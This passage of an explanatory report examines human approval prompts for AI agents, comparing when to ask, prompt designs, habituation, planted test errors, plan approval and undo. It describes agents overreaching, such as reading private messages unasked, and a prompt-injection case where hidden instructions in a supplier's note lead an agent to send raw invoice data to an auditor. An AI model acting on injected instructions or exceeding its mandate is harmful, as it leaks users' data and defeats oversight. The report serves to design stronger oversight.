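Model review may still be the better choice. If the difference in blocking is real, asking about all 18 actions stops about 0.4 more unwanted actions per person than asking about ten. At the earlier example's 50 cents a prompt, the eight extra prompts cost $4, so they are worth it only if an unwanted action does more than about $10 of harm. However, the model in this experiment referred every case of overreach to the user. If it had missed 17%, as Anthropic's reviewing model did on real cases, and users had answered the remaining prompts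 in the same way, the share blocked would have fallen from 54% to about 45%.

The experiment provides very little evidence about habituation, because eighteen prompts in 11 minutes may be too few to habituate anyone. In the app-store experiment described earlier, students saw an average of 71 warnings, and the steepest drop in Anthropic's test appeared after 50 or more prompts. Yan's figures for single actions show no sign of people tiring during the day, though this is a weak test because the afternoon and evening actions were different. People who had to approve every action let through 35% of the overreach in the afternoon and 29% in the evening. The figures were 42% and 37% with model review, and 61% and 60% with participants' own rules.

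The 2019 paper *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* describes a much longer reduction in prompts at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. In January 2014, the hospital's ordering software stopped showing warnings about drug combinations unless they were severe. Alerts of any kind appeared on 25.6% of about 242,000 medication orders in the five months before the change and on 16.0% of about 246,000 in the five months after. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians' acceptance of drug-combination warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

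The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the mix of warnings also changed. Before the change, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 warnings (2.1%), some severe and some milder. Afterwards, they accepted 175 of 4,461 (3.9%), and all the warnings were severe. If they had also accepted about 175 of the severe warnings before the change, they would have accepted 223 of the remaining 14,756, or 1.5%, which is plausible for milder warnings. Removing the milder warnings would then raise the overall rate to 3.9% even if clinicians were no more attentive than before. The paper acknowledges that a comparison of severe warnings alone might have shown no difference.

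The hospital's other alerts are a better test because their rules didn't change. If seeing fewer alerts had restored clinicians' attention in general, they should have accepted more of these warnings. Instead, acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicate prescription warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings. However, clinicians still saw an alert on about one order in six, which may have been enough to keep them habituated, and nobody checked whether each override was correct.

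These results suggest that designers can't count on better checking just because they have cut the number of prompts by a third or a half. Fewer prompts could still lead to better checking, since someone who never reaches her fiftieth prompt may well stay more alert than someone who does.

### Why people with their own rules blocked least

The 35 people who set their own rules faced 245 cases of overreach between them. This is what happened to those cases:

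| Participant's rule | Cases of overreach | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81.4%, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four kinds of action. They therefore had to make most decisions themselves during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 cases that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

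These participants fell behind because of how they answered the prompts, and the rules themselves did little harm. If they had denied overreach as often as the people asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 150 of the 245 cases (61%). This is slightly more than uniform prompting achieved, with seven fewer prompts per person.

It is unclear why they approved so much. Differences in who saw the prompts can't explain much of it. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompts for those actions, which left more permissive people to answer the rest. But a gap of 20 percentage points remains when every case of overreach is counted, whether or not it led to a prompt. By that count, 60.4% went ahead, compared with 40.3% when people had to approve every action.

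Setting the rules may have changed how people understood the prompts. Someone who has chosen "ask me first" for spending has already accepted that some spending will be fine, and she requested the prompt herself. She may also feel protected by the rules, although an "ask" rule protects her only if she says no when she should. Participants felt similarly in control under all three systems, including the one that blocked least. Yan didn't collect people's reasons for approving actions, so these explanations are guesses.

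Some people approved actions they had earlier said they would never want. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about similar cases, such as an assistant that reads private messages without being asked. On 56 occasions, someone with an "ask" rule faced a kind of overreach they had answered "never" to, and on 24 of those occasions they approved it.

A firmer rule would have helped most with private information. The tasks never required access to it, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of the 35 participants chose one. If all 35 had, the group's total would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%, level with model review. But they couldn't have known this when they set the rules. For the other three kinds of action, "never" would also have blocked things participants needed, such as the ride to the airport.

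### How much weight the experiment can bear

People sometimes welcome overreach. When asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, probably because they thought it was helpful. Without that action, the approval rate for overreach was 32% for people asked about every action, 40% with model review and 61% for people with their own rules. The order is the same with the call included, so the result doesn't depend on it.

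The low stakes matter more. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the consent screen said there were no right or wrong answers. People might well block more of the same actions on their own accounts. This should affect all three groups, though, so the catch rates are more doubtful than the differences between the groups.

Recruitment also changed partway through. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone because it was too small. Unusually permissive later recruits didn't create the difference, because it was already present in the original random sample. In that sample, people with their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. But only 16 people in the random sample had set their own rules, so the estimate is imprecise.

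The difference between own rules and uniform prompting remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference between own rules and model review narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

Even the strongest of these results applies only to complete systems. People who set their own rules had an extra task at the start, saw a different mix of prompts and had some actions blocked automatically. Any of these differences could have affected their answers. This version of consequence-based permission worked badly in the experiment, which is a good reason to test such systems on people before relying on them. But the experiment doesn't establish that asking only about high-stakes actions makes users careless.

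### Adding a confidence check to a consequence rule

Yan sorted all 18 actions in the experiment by hand. A real product has to do this automatically, and Yan's program uses a language model for it. On 100 tools that weren't used to write the model's instructions, the model's main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90%, and its full set of labels matched exactly for 69%.

Yan then simulated users who had banned one kind of action, such as deleting. Because of labelling errors, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The program's confidence rule refers labels scored below 0.6 to the user. Adding this rule cut the share of banned tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised needless prompts from 4% to 7%.

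The confidence rule raises the rates of both correct and needless prompts by three percentage points, but it adds more needless prompts because most tools don't belong to any one category. If 100 of 1,000 tools can delete things, the rule would catch three more of those 100 and add 27 needless prompts for the other 900. A user who denied only a third of unwanted actions, as people with their own rules did, would stop one of the three.

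These numbers are rough because so few tools fell below the threshold. Combining the rules in this way still left nearly four-fifths of the misses, because the model assigned high confidence to the wrong label. In a separate test, the program labelled ten difficult tools ten times each. Five of them received different action labels on different runs, and some of these unstable labels still had confidence above 0.6. Lowering the confidence score for labels that change between runs might catch more mistakes, but it would require more calls to the model.

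### Ranking actions by uncertainty, consequence or both

A simulation can compare the rules over far more actions than any experiment with people. *CASEL* describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how closely to check each action. In each of 20 repetitions, a simulated agent carries out 6,000 jobs of 20 actions each. Of the actions, 58% only read, 28% make reversible changes, and 14% are irreversible. Each action has a true chance of failing and a consequence scored between 0 and 1, and the software receives imperfect estimates of both.

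The software can let an action run or use one of three checks:

| Check | Share of failures it removes | Compute cost | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification by software | 58% | 1.0 | Any action |
| Trial run in a sandbox | 85% | 1.6 | Reversible changes |
| Approval by a person | 96% | 2.2 | Irreversible actions with an estimated consequence of at least 0.55 |

The main comparison gives every method the same checks and the same average amount of compute. Three of the methods rank actions and apply the strongest available check to those at the top. The first ranks by uncertainty, the estimated chance of failure, and corresponds to confidence-graded prompting. The second ranks by consequence and corresponds to stakes-graded prompting. The third ranks by the product of the two, the expected loss e × L.

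CASEL's full method instead adds up, for each action and each available check, the expected harm that would remain and penalties for computing and the user's time. It then picks the option with the lowest total. This is the same kind of calculation as the rule for when a prompt is worthwhile, but it covers more options than asking or acting.

| Method | Jobs with a serious failure | Average harm per job | Jobs with no failures at all | Actions sent to a person |
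|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
| Rank by uncertainty | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Rank by both multiplied | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| Full CASEL method | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |

A serious failure is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45. Ranking by consequence prevents the most serious failures but leaves the fewest jobs free of any failure, because it lets many small mistakes through. Ranking by uncertainty leaves the most jobs free of failure but prevents the fewest serious ones. Ranking by the product of the two gives the lowest average harm, as the expected-loss rule would predict. Ranking by uncertainty therefore suits a designer who cares equally about every mistake, while ranking by consequence suits one who mainly wants to avoid serious failures.

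The full method allows slightly more serious failures than ranking by the product, but it sends about 30% fewer actions to people. In a job of 20 actions, that is about 1.7 prompts instead of 2.5.

The simulation doesn't test uniform prompting. One version verifies every action, but it uses software to do so, and a serious failure still occurs in 15.47% of jobs. The simulation also tests a mild version of the confidence rule, in which only serious irreversible actions can go to a person. A pure confidence rule would also interrupt the user about an uncertain file search.

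### The assumption that people catch 96% of failures

CASEL's simulated reviewers catch far more errors than any real reviewers measured so far. Their 96% catch rate is about seven times the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers. Suppose 100 serious irreversible actions are about to fail and the software sends all of them to a person. Four would go ahead at the simulated catch rate, compared with 86 at the testers' rate. Software verification would let 42 through and use less than half the compute, so at the testers' rate, replacing it with a human prompt would make the system less safe and use more compute.

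This matters most for ranking by consequence, which sends twice as many actions to people as ranking by uncertainty does. The simulated catch rate also stays at 96% regardless of the number of prompts, so the results can't reflect any decline in users' care as prompts accumulate. If real users do become less careful, the methods that ask more often lose some of their advantage.

*CASEL* includes a test in which every check is half as effective. A person then catches 48% of failures, which is close to the 45% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught with a conventional prompt, but still more than Anthropic's testers caught. Serious failures rise to 21.0% of jobs with the full method and 24.3% with ranking by uncertainty, and the gap between the two shrinks from 7.7 percentage points to 3.3.

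Ranking by consequence also does better than ranking by uncertainty when software verification is the only available check, with serious failures in 15.47% of jobs rather than 19.25%. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on people, which makes the order of the two rules more believable than the size of the difference. The order still reflects the invented mix of actions, in which irreversible actions have consequences several times as large as those of reading. If all actions had similar consequences, ranking by uncertainty would do better.

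The software's estimates are also unusually good. It adjusts its failure probabilities using 40,000 labelled actions, while real agents are often badly overconfident. When the simulation halved the estimated probabilities, serious failures under the full method rose from 7.02% to 16.6%, because the software checked too little. Halving the estimated consequences had the same effect and raised serious failures to 18.8%.

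Approval prompts are also the wrong check for some mistakes. In another test, 10% of actions came from requests with a missing detail, so even a correctly executed action could be wrong. Letting the software ask what the user meant cut serious failures from 19.1% to 8.4% of jobs. This result again depends on an assumption, that a clarifying question removes 95% of such errors and an approval prompt only half. It is reasonable to assume a difference, because a user who is asked "Which of the two accounts should I pay?" can correct a misunderstanding that they might not notice if asked "Allow this payment?"

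### The comparison that is still missing

Other direct comparisons vary something besides the rule for when to ask. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. The strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more consistently than it affected whether users corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but didn't improve users' success at stopping the remaining ones by as much. This fits Yan's finding that changing the permission system didn't make people better at refusing what they saw.

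*Options, Not Clicks* compared ordinary consent prompts with approvals that users could reuse within set limits. But the sample was tiny, and three of the nine short tasks used only the system with reusable approvals. Zhou and colleagues compared scheduled checks with a single check at the end, but they measured time and preference, not how many errors people caught under each schedule. Turan compared different amounts of prompting, but only with a simulated reviewer, and suggested a study that would measure fatigue in real people.

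No published study compares uniform, stakes-graded and confidence-graded prompting over enough prompts to measure habituation. Such a study would give each group the same few hundred actions over several days, including some with serious consequences, and plant the same harmful actions early for some people and late for others. It would use real confidence scores. It would also have to record which harmful actions led to a prompt and which of those actions people denied, since a harmful action can get through either without a prompt or with a person's approval.

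If each person met one planted action that led to a prompt, the study would need about 100 people in the early group and 100 in the late group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the size of the drop in Anthropic's test. Detecting smaller differences between the rules would take many more people, or several planted actions for each person. However, people who notice one planted action may start looking for the next.

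## Changing what the prompt shows and demands

Besides choosing when to ask, designers choose what the prompt shows and what the user has to do to approve. A better design can raise q, the catch rate, without changing which actions lead to a prompt, but it usually has drawbacks. The shop owner may spend longer on each prompt, which raises c, and deny more good actions, which raises f.

A design can also work well the first time someone sees it and badly the fiftieth time. Some experiments showed each person a new design only once, while others tested it after dozens of repetitions. The repeated tests are more useful for judging an agent that asks for confirmation all day.

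### Changing the appearance

People look less at a prompt that matches the one they remember, so a prompt that keeps changing should hold their attention longer. Researchers call such warnings polymorphic. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues tested them in the five-day brain-scan experiment described earlier (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, 2017). The 15 participants saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that rotated through four versions: one with a warning symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that zoomed in.

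Attention to changing warnings still fell, but more slowly than attention to fixed ones. Participants made about 0.115 fewer fixations with each showing of a fixed warning and 0.091 fewer with each showing of a changing one. Over the week's 20 showings, the difference adds up to only about half a fixation out of eight or nine. But it lasted all week, even though participants had seen each version about a hundred times by the end, so a designer may need only a few versions.

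The benefit was larger in the three-week app-store experiment, which measured decisions. The researchers made 16 versions of the permission warning, half of them animated, and rotated students through four at a time. By the end, students who saw the varying warnings still refused 76% of forbidden apps, compared with 55% for students who saw a fixed warning. Each further varying warning reduced the odds of refusing by about 1.2%, less than half as much as a fixed one did, so the benefit lasted through dozens of repetitions.

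Changing a prompt's appearance may bring the shop owner's attention back to it, but it won't help her understand what a shell command does. Changing prompts can also irritate people, whereas the aim, in a remark quoted in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), is for them to "pay attention without being annoyed". Someone who rarely sees the same prompt twice may also find it harder to recognise a fake one. Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and using the changing design for important ones.

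### Making people handle the key field

Another approach is to make the user interact with the part of the prompt that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) had 872 people dismiss as many nearly identical dialogs as they could. A line in each dialog gave the number dismissed so far, which participants didn't need to know. Later, without warning, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

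After about 22 ordinary dialogs, 13% of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. Making the line yellow on black only raised that share to at most 20%. When people had to sweep the cursor across the line before the "Yes" button would work, 58% noticed. The first sweep took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do. With practice, the whole dialog took under five seconds, three or four seconds longer than the ordinary one.

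This experiment didn't show whether repetition weakened the sweep design, because everyone had seen many dialogs before the change. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) therefore varied the number of repetitions, and *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of that experiment. The table shows the share of people who noticed the instruction immediately.

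| Dialogs before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Sweep, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Sweep, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In 2014, repetition didn't seem to weaken the sweep design. In 2019, the design still did much better than the ordinary dialog after 20 repetitions, but it had lost a third of its effect, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. Forcing people to interact with the field probably slows habituation but doesn't prevent it.

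Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that people who disliked sweeping had more reason to try "No" once it became available, so annoyance may also explain some of the advantage. The experiment was simpler than reviewing an agent's actions, because participants only had to notice an instruction and follow it. A designer also has to know which field matters. If someone has forged the printer's invoice with a false account number, making the shop owner sweep over the amount won't help her.

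### Delays and typed confirmation

A delay disables the approve button for a few seconds to give the user time to read. Typed confirmation makes the user retype the important detail. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested both in two earlier experiments, in which each person saw only one dialog and thought it was real.

Participants believed they were reviewing online games. In the first experiment, a site asked them to install a Microsoft plug-in, but some saw a dialog listing the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, a game asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. The delayed versions also had a moving highlight that drew attention to the key field.

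| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Granted access to all files | Granted access to a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | – | – | 19% | 24% |
| Retype the key field | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

With the ordinary dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to whether users installed the software. The five-second delay halved suspicious installations and barely affected genuine ones, raising d′, a measure of how well users told the two apart, from about 0.1 to 0.7.

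The ten-second delay in the second experiment mostly made people give up. Only 19% gave the game access to all their files, but only 24% granted the harmless request, and d′ was about 0.2, the same as for the ordinary dialog. Retyping had a higher d′, about 0.7, but it also put off most people who had a harmless request. These groups had only about 30 to 40 people each, so the figures are rough.

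People can also read a warning sign and go ahead anyway. Of the 31 people who retyped the misspelled publisher's name and then installed the software, 23 could pick out that name afterwards. In the pilot study, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Both designs still helped after repetition in the experiment with the changing instruction. With the highlight and delay, 59% of people noticed the change at once. With retyping, 74% did, the most of any design. In the 2014 experiment, repetition weakened some designs but not the two that made people handle the text, retyping and sweeping. A delay may therefore wear off sooner than retyping, since people can look elsewhere while they wait. Retyping is slow and doesn't get much faster with practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest it for cases where a mistake would be particularly severe.

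The text a user types to confirm an action should change from one prompt to the next. Typing "delete" could become as automatic as clicking "Allow", but typing the folder's name at least requires the user to look at it.

Delaying when the user can approve an action could make her trust the agent more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's replies. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, and many people took a longer wait as a sign that the model was deliberating. The study delayed replies rather than an approve button, but a designer should still make clear that the pause is there for the user to check the action.

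### Committing to a judgment first

Someone who sees the agent's proposal first may check only whether it looks plausible. A cognitive forcing function makes the person think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own answer first. The shop owner's assistant could ask how much she expects to pay the printer before it shows her the $1,840. If she types $1,480, the assistant can point out the difference even when she wouldn't have noticed it.

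Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people relied less on wrong suggestions when the interface made them consider why the AI might be mistaken than when it only explained the suggestion. Stricter designs led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

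Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can make people defer to an AI more. The favourable evidence comes mainly from one-off decisions, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person has to commit to an answer 50 times.

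It also matters whether people think during the interruption or just wait. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay and then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages. One group could have the AI write text for them only after they had stated a position and an argument for it. Another group got the same feature after a matching delay, however little they had written. The first group checked the passages faster and was about as accurate at spotting flawed ones. Thinking first therefore seems to have prepared people to check faster than waiting did, but it didn't clearly raise the catch rate. The researchers recruited the second group later, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

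For agents, this approach works only when the user already has an opinion. The shop owner knows roughly what the printer charges, but few people could write down the shell command they expect before seeing it.

### Showing arguments, history and consequences

Closer attention won't help if the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine. Hossain and colleagues built their experiment around cases like this, where an action is harmful because of what the agent did earlier.

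The volunteers made 960 decisions. Twenty of them saw the conventional prompt, and three other groups of 20 saw more information. The first of these groups saw the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and recipient. The second also saw the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The third used the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contains the same facts as the log but organises them around the action's overall effect. In the auditor example, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it. The reviewer can open the log entries behind this summary, but the ledger includes no judgement on whether the action breaks the rules.

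| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

From the first row to the last, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, while wrong denials rose from 8% to 14%. Part of the improvement came from people becoming more willing to deny actions. If wrong denials had risen to 14% but people had been no better at telling good actions from bad, the catch rate would have risen only to about 57%. The other 18 or so percentage points came from people getting better at telling them apart, as d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

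Most of the gain came from adding information. The ledger, which was meant to organise the same facts better, may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Decisions took about five seconds less with the ledger. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each design, perhaps because one short statement can't explain a long chain.

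The ledger also depends on software to work out the consequence. The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in a separate test the software missed 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make reviewers less careful, though they haven't tested this. When the software blocked suspicious actions itself, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 in 120 runs to 6, while its completed harmless jobs fell only from 104 to 100. If software can detect a violation reliably, blocking it may be safer than explaining it to a person. The researchers suggest having people decide the cases where the software lacks evidence.

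Twelve decisions per person are too few to show habituation. After 200 harmless payments, the shop owner may skim the now-familiar sentence about consequences. Nobody has tested whether the gain lasts through that many repetitions.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A company can check whether people read its prompts by planting harmful actions that it never intends to run. Anthropic did this once per person in its test of 1,053 coders. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors routinely and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

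A catch rate based on a few planted errors is imprecise. If a user catches 9 of 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 planted errors spread over many users, the margin is about 3 points. The method is therefore better for comparing two prompt designs than for judging one person.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, since they make harmful prompts more common and show users what they missed. The evidence is indirect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants often missed hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed faulty work when a visible check failed. In earlier interviews, one person said finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". The researchers don't know how long this renewed care lasts.

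A penalty for mistakes may help too. In a second experiment by Busse and colleagues, people could earn up to 50 cents but lost everything they had earned so far if they accepted a bad dialog. This incentive reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. People who lost more on their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards, but the correlation was weak (0.13). Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of planted errors with agents, so it isn't known whether planted errors would keep people attentive for weeks.

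The main objection to planting errors is that it adds prompts, which may reduce the attention it is meant to protect. Anthropic avoided this by changing the text of a prompt that was due to appear anyway. In ordinary use, though, each planted error the user caught would still lead to a second prompt for the real action.

Planted errors could also damage trust. A user who knows that some alarming prompts are fake may assume a real one is a test and approve it. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance, and that people may learn to pass the tests without reviewing anything else more carefully. Users should at least know that tests happen, and a planted action should never run, even if the user approves it.

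### Approving a plan instead of each step

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The shop owner could approve "update the invoices, email the statement to the accountant, pay the printer" and let the assistant carry it out. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so people seem willing to challenge them.

A plan is easiest to correct before any work has been done, but it leaves out details the agent hasn't discovered yet. A plan to "pay the printer" doesn't give the account number on a forged invoice. In the auditor example, the plan would have said to send the auditor a report, which is what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan this way is risky if the agent reads a malicious web page halfway through the job.

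Approval of a plan should cover only the actions the plan describes. Software should check each call against the plan and ask again if the agent departs from it. Details that appear after approval, such as the payment amount, need their own prompt if the stakes are high. For reversible work, the agent can instead finish a batch and show all the changes together, so the user can judge related edits as a group.

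There is no good evidence on whether people keep reading plans after approving hundreds. Any advantage plans gain from being rare would shrink if an agent produced one for every small request.

### Offering undo instead of asking

Interface designers have long argued that software should let people undo mistakes instead of asking them to confirm every action. People often click "Yes" out of habit and notice the mistake a moment later, too late for the confirmation prompt to prevent it. An undo button would still let them reverse the action.

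The argument can be put in terms of the earlier cost rule. Suppose it costs r to reverse an error, and the user notices as many errors afterwards as she would have caught at a prompt. If the agent asks, the expected cost is c + e × (1 − q) × L. If it acts and lets her undo the action, the cost is e × q × r + e × (1 − q) × L. Undo is cheaper when

e × q × r < c.

For example, the shop owner's assistant is 70% sure that a folder contains only duplicates. If it moves the folder to the trash, she can restore it for about 25 cents' worth of her time. With a catch rate of 45%, the left side is 30% × 45% × 25 cents, or about 3 cents. That is far less than the 50 cents a prompt costs, so the assistant should move the folder without asking.

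If nobody can reverse the action, r is the whole loss L, and the condition becomes e × q × L < c, the ordinary rule for when asking isn't worthwhile, so undo adds nothing. If the assistant would be permanently deleting a folder worth $200, the left side is $27, and the assistant should ask. The same goes for most payments, leaked data and messages that someone has already read.

Software can sometimes create the chance to undo. For example, an email program can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it so that the user can cancel. But she has to be watching, and people often hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. The formula also assumes that she notices as many errors later as she would at a prompt. Without a prompt to interrupt her, she may notice fewer, and only after the agent has done more work that depends on them. Undo therefore works best when the user also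 gets a clear list of what changed.

### Keeping the demanding prompt rare

Designers don't have to use all of these designs on every prompt. In the earlier example, they could treat the 80 edits, 15 messages and 5 payments differently from one another.

| Actions | What the shop owner sees |
|---|---|
| 80 reversible edits | No prompt, but a list of changes with an undo button |
| 15 outgoing messages | A short prompt with the exact recipient, text and attachment |
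| 5 irreversible payments | A prompt that looks different, asks what she expects to pay, then shows the amount, the account and where the agent got them |

The payment prompt should look and work differently from the others, so that habituation to routine prompts is less likely to carry over to it.

Hossain and colleagues' results give a rough idea of when a more demanding prompt is worth its cost. Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger raised the catch rate by about 31 percentage points, but it took 17 seconds longer and led to about six more wrong denials per hundred good actions. At $30 an hour, the added time costs about 14 cents. If each wrong denial costs $10, the time and the denials together add about 70 cents per prompt.

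A payment has an expected loss of $40, so the higher catch rate saves about $12, far more than the extra cost. An edit has an expected loss of 10 cents, so the higher catch rate saves only 3 cents. The savings and extra cost are closer for messages, where the ledger would save $1.23 on each and cost about 67 cents more, for a net gain of 57 cents.

Using the demanding prompt for messages too would gain about $8.50 over 15 messages, but the shop owner would then see it 20 times instead of 5. With $200 at risk in payments, the gain disappears if the extra repetition lowers her catch rate on payments by a little over four percentage points. In the 2019 replication, 20 repetitions cut the share of people who noticed the change by 18 points, even with the sweep design. The designer should therefore use the demanding prompt only for payments unless a test shows that people keep reading it.
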